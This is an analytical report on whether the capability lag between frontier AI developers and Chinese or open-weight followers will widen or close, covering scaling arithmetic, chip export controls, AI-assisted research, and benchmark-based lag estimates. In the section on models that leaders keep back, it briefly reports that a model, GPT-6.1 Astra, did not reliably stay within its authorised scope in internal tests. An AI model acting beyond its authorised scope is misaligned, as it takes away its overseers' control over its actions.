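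For measures without an upper bound, growth in proportion to log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, is the dividing line between gaps that widen and gaps that close. If we ignore the starting compute, the logarithm of each developer's compute after t years is t × ln 14.7 for the leader and t × ln 4.2 for the follower. The difference between these logarithms increases by ln 3.5, or 1.25, every year, so the gap widens on a measure that rises in proportion to log C. However, the ratio between them is always 1.87, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference of ln 1.87, or 0.63.

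On a measure equal to log log C, the follower therefore stays behind by the same amount forever. An unbounded measure converges only if it grows more slowly than that, meaning that P(C) / log log C goes to zero. (The theorem also requires that P's rate of increase relative to log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes some oddly shaped measures.)

This condition is very demanding. Increasing C a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. An unbounded measure that grows even more slowly would barely register AI progress. In practice, then, whether a measure converges nearly always depends on whether it has a ceiling.

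The answer can easily change depending on how reliability is measured. Suppose a model's error rate on some task is proportional to its avoidable loss, so that it falls as C^(−0.155). The error rate is bounded because it can't go below zero. But many engineers count reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. This is equivalent to measuring log(1/error rate), which equals 0.155 × log C plus a constant. It has no upper bound and grows much faster than log log C, so by this measure the leader's advantage increases forever.

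For example, suppose both developers start with an error rate of 10%. Halving it takes about 90 times the effective compute, an increase the leader achieves every 20 months and the follower every 37. After ten years, the leader's model makes an error 0.16% of the time and the follower's 1.1%. The two rates are less than one percentage point apart, but the follower's model makes about seven times as many mistakes.

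If a model must get every step of a task right, and its error rate on each independent step is ε, it completes the task half the time when the task has about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. In the same example, both models start at about 7 steps. Ten years later, the leader's model can handle about 450 steps and the follower's 64.

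The ECI is probably also a mighty measure, because Ho and colleagues model the underlying capability as linear in the logarithm of training compute, though they caution that the true relationship might not be linear.

The theorem guarantees convergence on bounded measures but does not establish when it will happen. It also assumes that followers keep receiving better hardware and methods. Fogelson and colleagues note that leaders may keep some of their methods secret, which slows convergence without preventing it as long as some progress remains shared. If the follower's methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year while the leader's improved by a factor of 3, the difference in loss would peak at 0.38, compared with 0.19 under equal access. After ten years it would still be 0.26, more than three times as large as under equal access.

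### How both sides can be right about one follower

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's code every few hours of work and wants it to be correct as often as possible within that interval. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so she gradually stops noticing the difference between the leader's model and a cheaper one. The other engineer wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. Task length has no maximum, so he keeps gaining from the leader's model.

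The paper's charts assume that both developers start at GPT-4's level, that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed. With these constants, the difference in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten years. By then, the leader's agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 14,000 hours, while the follower's agent has the same chance on a 67-hour task. Fogelson and colleagues describe the charts as stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

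The same thing happens with an ordinary benchmark. Suppose the leader and a constant-budget follower both start at 130 on the ECI. The leader gains 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace according to Epoch AI. The follower gains 53% as much, or 7.5 points a year. The table shows what they would score on ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21).

| Years | Leader's score | Follower's score | Benchmark gap (percentage points) | ECI gap (points) | Lag (months) |
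|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 15.9% | 27 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 47.6% | 46 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 81.4% | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 95.5% | 5 | 26 | 22 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1 | 33 | 28 |

Between the second year and the fifth, the gap on ARC-AGI shrinks from 46 points to 1, while the lag grows from 11 months to 28. If five ECI points still correspond to a doubling of task length, the leader's model in the fifth year can handle tasks about 90 times as long as the follower's can. Anyone who looked only at ARC-AGI would conclude that the follower had caught up, but the gap would reappear once researchers switched to a harder benchmark.

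The right measure depends on what people use the models for. Some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. For these, the date a follower reaches the threshold matters, however far ahead the leader is by then. A constant-budget follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach today's frontier in 19 months. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can delay a rival from getting such capabilities but can't prevent it forever.

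Other rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model performs best, a follower that is one percentage point behind gets nothing. In chess, any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine has no further value to someone who only wants to defeat human players. But when two engines play each other, the stronger one can still win.

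## The case that the gap widens

The convergence argument depends on followers receiving better chips and better methods every year. People who expect the gap to widen doubt this. They think export controls will leave Chinese developers short of chips, and that leading companies will use their own models to speed up their research and will release less of what they build.

### Chips and data centres

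Leading American AI companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. Export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the most powerful American chips, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough of their own. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed that the overall compute gap had hardly changed so far, but he thinks the new American data centres and China's limited chip supply could widen it in the near term.

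Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that projects the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers have no access to extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and they can't make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

Suppose a follower had only Huawei's output and the leader had only Nvidia's. If their methods were equally good, the follower would be 14 months behind in 2026 and 17 months behind in 2027 under the illustrative growth factors. This exaggerates the present gap, because Chinese developers also use American chips.

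A follower may have even less compute for research than its total compute suggests. In a January 2026 discussion in Beijing, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said that delivering existing products used up the vast majority of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

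Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said at the same event that the gap might be widening. Ho, who mistakenly calls him the company's chief executive, quotes this remark in his discussion of chips. But the reason Tang gave was that American models are mostly closed, so his remark isn't direct evidence about chips.

American chips also reach Chinese developers despite the controls. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not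 passed the bill. According to eWeek, Washington also approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in late 2025, although Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases.

These are large quantities for a follower. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth more than ten times what Zhipu AI spent on research compute in the period Denain and Wu studied. But even a shipment that doubled a follower's compute would shorten its lag by only three months, and the follower would need more and more chips to stay that close.

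Domestic chips could eventually solve this problem. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* repeats a Reuters report that Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, though Zhipu has not confirmed this. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* says that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, judged their performance inadequate and used Nvidia chips for at least part of a training run. Ho thinks China is more likely to catch up in chip production the further ahead one looks, but he doesn't expect the gap between Chinese and American AI to narrow much in the next two or three years.

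The United States has restricted chip sales for several years without a clear increase in the lag. Anthropic argues that smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation have made up for the missing chips. That may be right, but then the record so far can't confirm that chip shortages widen the gap. If governments closed those routes, the claim would be easier to test.

### AI that speeds up its developer's research

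A leader can use better models in its own research than followers can, and it can run more copies of them. If those models help find better training methods, the leader's advantage in compute also gives it an advantage in algorithms. In April 2026 Ho described the gains from this as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expects them to grow within a few years, and thinks they could then widen the gap in capabilities even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

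In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

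Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports newer figures from the documents for Anthropic's planned share offering. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the three months to September, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The company tells investors that this use speeds up its development and strengthens its lead.

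None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. In a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that rate.

AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, treating shares of work as shares of time. The parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the company's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

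Still, suppose the leader did double the pace of its algorithmic progress, so that its methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. Suppose also that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, raises its spending as fast as the leader does, and still improves its methods threefold a year. The table shows what would happen.

| Years after the speed-up | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Gap (ECI points) | Lag (months) |
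|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 12 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 30× | 18 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 90× | 23 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 270× | 29 | 17.7 |

In the first year, the gap in points grows by half, but the lag hardly changes because the follower spends most of that year making progress that the leader made before its research sped up. A steady lag therefore doesn't rule out a divergence that began within the past several months, which would show up sooner in the gap in points.

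However, the follower's methods will probably also improve faster than before, because followers can use AI in their research too, and that AI may be the leader's. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research and development. The leader's exclusive benefit comes from how much better its in-house models are than those followers can build or rent, and from how many copies it can afford to run.

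Outsiders have little data for estimating that benefit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies automate, and proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of their research spending that goes to capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that current evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

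### Models that leaders keep back

In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang said that the gap might be widening because American models are mostly "closed-source". In eWeek's version, he said that the United States has many models it hasn't released. The difference matters to a follower because researchers can test a closed model that is on sale, and followers can train on its outputs, but neither is possible with an unreleased model.

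Leading developers have recently held back both whole models and particular functions. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, but only to selected partners. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

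If the leader's best in-house model is three months ahead of its best public one, a follower four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the in-house one. As with late access to methods, this lag keeps growing only if the delay before release keeps growing or leaders stop releasing their models.

Restricting one function has a narrower effect. Followers can still study how GPT-6 Astra writes ordinary code or solves mathematical problems, so they lose out mainly in cybersecurity. Shelving a model deprives them of more, but it can also hurt the leader. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so it would be a risky research assistant for OpenAI's own staff too. A company that doesn't sell a model also gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one.

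Followers can learn even from a model they can't use, because its existence shows that a capability is achievable. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, said at the Beijing event that once someone has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months. He thought they were weaker at exploring unproven ideas. If he is right, a leader would hurt followers more by hiding that a new approach exists than by announcing a model and restricting access to it.

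Tang sounded more optimistic in June 2026, five months after his warning. Shen reports in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?* that he predicted a Chinese model could match Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship, before the end of the year. Elon Musk thought it would probably take until the first quarter of 2027.

### Could policy lock in a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic combines the arguments about chips, AI-assisted research and distillation into a forecast with two scenarios for 2028. In one, governments have curbed chip smuggling, access to offshore data centres and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the other, the loopholes remain open and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

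Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it sells closed models and Chinese developers offer cheaper alternatives. In the paper, it asks the US government to restrict those competitors' access to chips and American models and to promote exports of American AI. That interest is a reason to check the forecast's numbers, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both sides had equally good methods, the formula would give a lag of 10.7 months. If Chinese developers also learned of new methods three months late, the lag would be about 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's range.

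A 24-month lead, the upper end, is much harder to reach. The leader's effective compute grows 216-fold in 24 months, so a follower that far behind would have 216 times less of it. If the follower had 11 times less compute, its methods would also have to be about 2.7 years out of date. Even the follower restricted to Huawei's chips in 2027 would be only 17 months behind if it had the leader's methods. So a 24-month lead requires leaders to keep their methods secret for a long time, or to improve them much faster than followers can.

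### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead becomes permanent. It models two economies whose AI can do any job a person can. The leader starts with better technology, wider use of AI and more hardware. Imitation and investment by the follower then tend to shrink these gaps, while the gaps tend to widen by reinforcing one another.

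In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful, x is the gap in technology and z is the gap in how widely each economy uses AI. Once the head start has faded, they change each year by

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λₓ means that a technology lead shrinks by itself, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. A negative λ_z does the same for the lead in use. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. When both λs are negative, the lead still grows if

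βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower imitates the leader as quickly as before. A shortage of hardware does not necessarily help the follower, because the leader can use its higher income to buy more.

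If λₓ is positive, a technology lead compounds and the gap grows regardless. Sytsma uses a positive λₓ to represent AI that accelerates AI research.

He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The economies converged in about 21% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend heavily on the values he allowed, so they are not probabilities. He drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a technology lead reinforced itself in roughly five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the runs in which technology leads faded by themselves, more than half converged.

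The length of the head start had little effect on whether the economies converged. When investment responded quickly to differences in productivity, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months left the share that converged at about a fifth but raised the share with a hundredfold income gap from 46% to 62%. In this model, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would not make a lead permanent, but a longer head start makes the eventual gap larger if the feedback is already strong enough to sustain it.

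Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs where technology leads weren't self-reinforcing, but in only 6% of the runs where they were.

Much therefore depends on how strongly AI accelerates research and how much of the benefit the leader keeps. Sytsma got his highest value of λₓ by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the quality of the technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after followers copy the rest. His formula then gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. The twofold acceleration that Anthropic has not yet sustained would give 0.18. If followers copied the whole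 gain, λₓ would be zero.

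## What measurements of the lag since 2023 show

In 2026, published estimates of the lag ran from one and a half months to ten. Most compared the same few models. The estimates differed mainly because analysts chose different tests and counted the months differently.

Epoch AI has published the longest series, but two government bodies now run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. Independent estimates include yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

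| Source | Comparison | Period or model | How it counts | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open against closed | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | Average over capability levels | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Open against closed | Jan – May 2026 | Average over days, lenient on ties | 4 (6 if strict) |
| Epoch AI | China against US | 2023 – Dec 2025 | Average over days, ties within 1 point | 7 (range 4–14) |
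| CAISI | China against US | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | Closest US model, and trend lines | 8 |
| CAISI | China against US | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Closest US model | 6 (4 in cyber) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open against closed | 2023 – 2026 | Time between passing the same score | 8–10 private, 4–6 public |
| yaroslavvb | Open against closed | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | First closed model with at least the same score | 3.4 |
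| UK AISI | Open against closed, cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Closest closed model | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | China against US | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Neighbouring US models | 4.4–5.3 on the ECI, 1.5 on Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch AI | Open against closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, Oct 2026 | Epoch's own cyber index | 6–7 |

### How a rule about ties turns six months into four

Epoch AI averaged the daily lag between open-weight and frontier models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with a frontier model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. To make each version, its analysts drew a random sample from all the benchmark scores and recalculated the whole index.

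This rule can halve the measured lag. On 1 March 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025. If a follower has to score at least as high as the frontier model, Kimi K2.5 had only caught up with the frontier of 6 August 2025, and its lag was 6.8 months. Under the rule, it counts as level with GPT-5 if it beat GPT-5 in 5% of the recalculations. Its lag then falls to 3.4 months, because the frontier stayed close to GPT-5's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

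Depending on the method, a shortfall of 1.8 points therefore adds either nothing or more than three months to the measured lag. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the shortfall may reasonably be treated as uncertain. However, under the 5% rule every close call goes in the follower's favour, while a direct comparison of the best estimates can err in either direction. This makes six months the better central figure for early 2026.

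Epoch AI used a different method for its earlier estimate, in October 2025. It drew one line through the best open-weight models and another through the best models of any kind, then measured the distance between them in months at each capability level. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3), rounded to three months in the headline. The average capability gap was 7 points (interval: 0 to 14).

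That method could measure the lag only at levels that open-weight models had already reached. The best open-weight model in the data, DeepSeek's updated R1, scored 139.6 points, while GPT-5 scored 150. The average left out most of the levels in between, however long followers had been trying to reach them. Epoch AI also warned of an error in the other direction, because it did not yet have scores for several newer open-weight models, which made the current gap look larger than it was.

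The change from "three months" to "four months" is not evidence that the lag grew, because the estimates differ by half a month, the older one has an interval four months wide, and the method changed between the two.

The comparison of China and the United States gives a longer lag for almost the same years. Epoch AI again measured the lag for each day, and counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. That lag has a large effect on an average over days but very little on an average over capability levels, because GPT-4 was only one step on the scale.

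The measured lag also depends on whether it includes Meta's models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model in the world, so open-weight models had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Llama is American, so it did not close the lag for Chinese models.

Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, but the lag was about eight and a half months when the series ended at the end of 2025. By then, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3, released that April.

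### Why CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI's statistical method resembles the ECI's, except that its formula has no slope term, so it treats every task as separating strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and then converts capability into points. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

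DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The American model closest in score to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. Trend lines through the two countries' best models were also roughly eight months apart.

Epoch AI and CAISI both rate V4 Pro close to GPT-5. On Epoch's index it scores 149.2 points, less than one point below GPT-5. Much of the difference between their estimates of the lag comes from the starting date. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, 8.5 months after GPT-5 came out. But the frontier stayed at GPT-5's level until mid-November 2025, and counting from then gives a lag of only 5.2 months.

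The two institutions also measured different followers, with CAISI measuring DeepSeek and Epoch AI using whichever open-weight model was best on each day. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek's V4 Pro and scored about two points higher.

DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks gave a much more flattering result. On those tests, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Nevertheless, its conclusion depends heavily on three of the nine tests:

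| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| The other six tests | 79–100% | 74–97% |

On each of the other six tests, V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. Three of the six are mathematics competitions on which both models scored at least 96%, too high to show much of a difference, so the close results don't make the three large gaps misleading. But outsiders can't check one of the most important results, because PortBench is CAISI's own test and its tasks are secret.

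Two months later, CAISI found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The apparent fall in the Chinese lag from eight months to six may be due as much to the change in tests as to the change in models. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro differed by about two percentage points or less on every shared test outside cyber, and GLM-5.2 did slightly worse on PortBench. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also included no abstract reasoning tests, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

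CAISI's comparisons can also overstate the practical difference between American and Chinese models for ordinary customers, especially in cyber. For its capability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get versions that block some requests of the kind tested.

CAISI did make some effort to be fair to the followers. It reproduced results Zhipu AI had published, to make sure its own set-up was not lowering the model's scores. It also used a mathematics prompt supplied by the company, without which scores would have been 5–10% lower.

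### Public tests, private tests and different skills

The analysis of 17 benchmarks covers nine public tests and eight private ones. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

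Training towards the public tests probably explains part of this difference, but two problems with the private tests could also make the private lag look too long. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, so that the developer never sees the questions. Some of these companies run the models badly, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped closed models.

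The lag on a single private test can differ greatly from the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that by the summer of 2025, open-weight models had still not matched the advance OpenAI's o1 models made 11 months earlier on WeirdML, the set of unusual programming tasks. On the ECI, by contrast, R1 passed o1-preview after four months.

The measured lag also varies by subject, even on public tests, so a single lag for "capability" is an average across subjects. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

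UK AISI's cyber results suggest a shorter lag than before. On 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older. The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this second result weaker because it has few such networks.

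The institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so a lag of four to seven months is an improvement for the followers. But those earlier results are unpublished, and the institute warns that the new results don't show whether followers can match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

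In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI's next model, was six to seven months behind on an index built from cyber tests. Even counted back from the date of the report, that is before GPT-5.5 went on sale, so by this measure the best open-weight model had still not matched GPT-5.5's jump. The rise from "four to seven" months to "six to seven" is too small to show that the lag had started growing again, particularly because the two institutions used different tests.

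### Models that outsiders can't test, and gaps that are still open

All these figures describe models that outsiders could test, and leading developers sometimes hold back their best ones. Leaving those out affects the gap in points more than the backward lag. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, against 155.5 for Kimi K3. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap in points but doesn't change Kimi K3's lag, which depends on when the frontier passed 155.5. An unreleased model lengthens the backward lag only if it reached the follower's level before any released model did.

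The forward measure, which runs from a frontier model's release until a follower matches it, gives longer lags. On the ECI, Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, after 8.4 months. Kimi K3 passed Gemini 3 Pro after less than eight months.

These times are getting shorter, but most of the drop came at the beginning, when Chinese companies had only just started building large language models. Each later drop is about a month or less. The series also leaves out frontier models that followers haven't matched yet, which is where a slowdown would appear first.

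In August 2026, SemiAnalysis found a much steeper fall in the lag. It divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concluded that the catch-up time halves with each era.

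Three eras are very few for such a rule, and the result depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Open-weight developers took six months to pass it, which is about 30% shorter than 8.5 months rather than 50% shorter.

The lag fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 months in the agent era, but it grew from about two frontier releases to almost three. This is because the leading laboratories released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

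### Two claims that the lead had disappeared

In March 2026, a Stanford comparison put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a chat leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. A percentage of a leaderboard rating doesn't mean much, so this small gap doesn't show that the models are nearly tied.

Such leaderboards usually use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Suppose the leader is rated 1,500, so that 2.7% is about 40 points. The leader should then win

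1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 56%

of its comparisons. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the leader would still win 56% of the time, but its advantage would now be 1.6%. The size of the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point.

A 56% win rate is still a small advantage, and many users would hardly notice the difference in an ordinary conversation. The rate doesn't measure how many months separate the models. The small models in Epoch AI's gaming-card study were 12 months behind on a chat leaderboard of this kind, their longest lag on any test in that study. Everyday questions also rarely involve the difficult work on which CAISI found the largest differences.

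Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a more serious challenge to the American lead. A day after the release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in the evaluation company Arena's web-page design ranking. In Arena's general ranking, it was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

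In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and that none seriously tested mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

The measured lag also depends on the index. Kimi K3 was a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up in some kinds of programming, which matters to many customers, but the headline was about AI as a whole.

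A week after the release, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a large gap in cyber capabilities between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models. The test included 41 known weaknesses in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

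The two institutes' results show a lag, but the institutes did not estimate it in months, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. According to The Decoder, the results fit the earlier British estimate of four to seven months.

Later measurements still show a lead. Epoch AI's eventual score for Kimi K3 put it slightly above OpenAI's best model from February, which again meant a lag of about five months. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. The cyber index put the lag at six to seven months in October. The shortest of these lags comes from Raschka's measurement of 3 December, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo almost six.

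### Is there a trend?

Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag of open-weight models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and had grown since. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 only 25 days apart, in December 2024 and January 2025, so the direction of the trend depends on which release it starts from.

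The table applies one rule to successive models, counting each model's lag from the last day on which the frontier's ECI score was no higher than its own. The scores come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, except Kimi K3's, which is a preliminary estimate by scaling01.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Frontier last stood no higher on | Lag on release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.8 | 15 Apr 2025 | 3.3 |
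| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 15 Apr 2025 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 6 Aug 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 149.9 | 6 Aug 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 | 17 Nov 2025 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 155.5 | 4 Feb 2026 | 5.3 |

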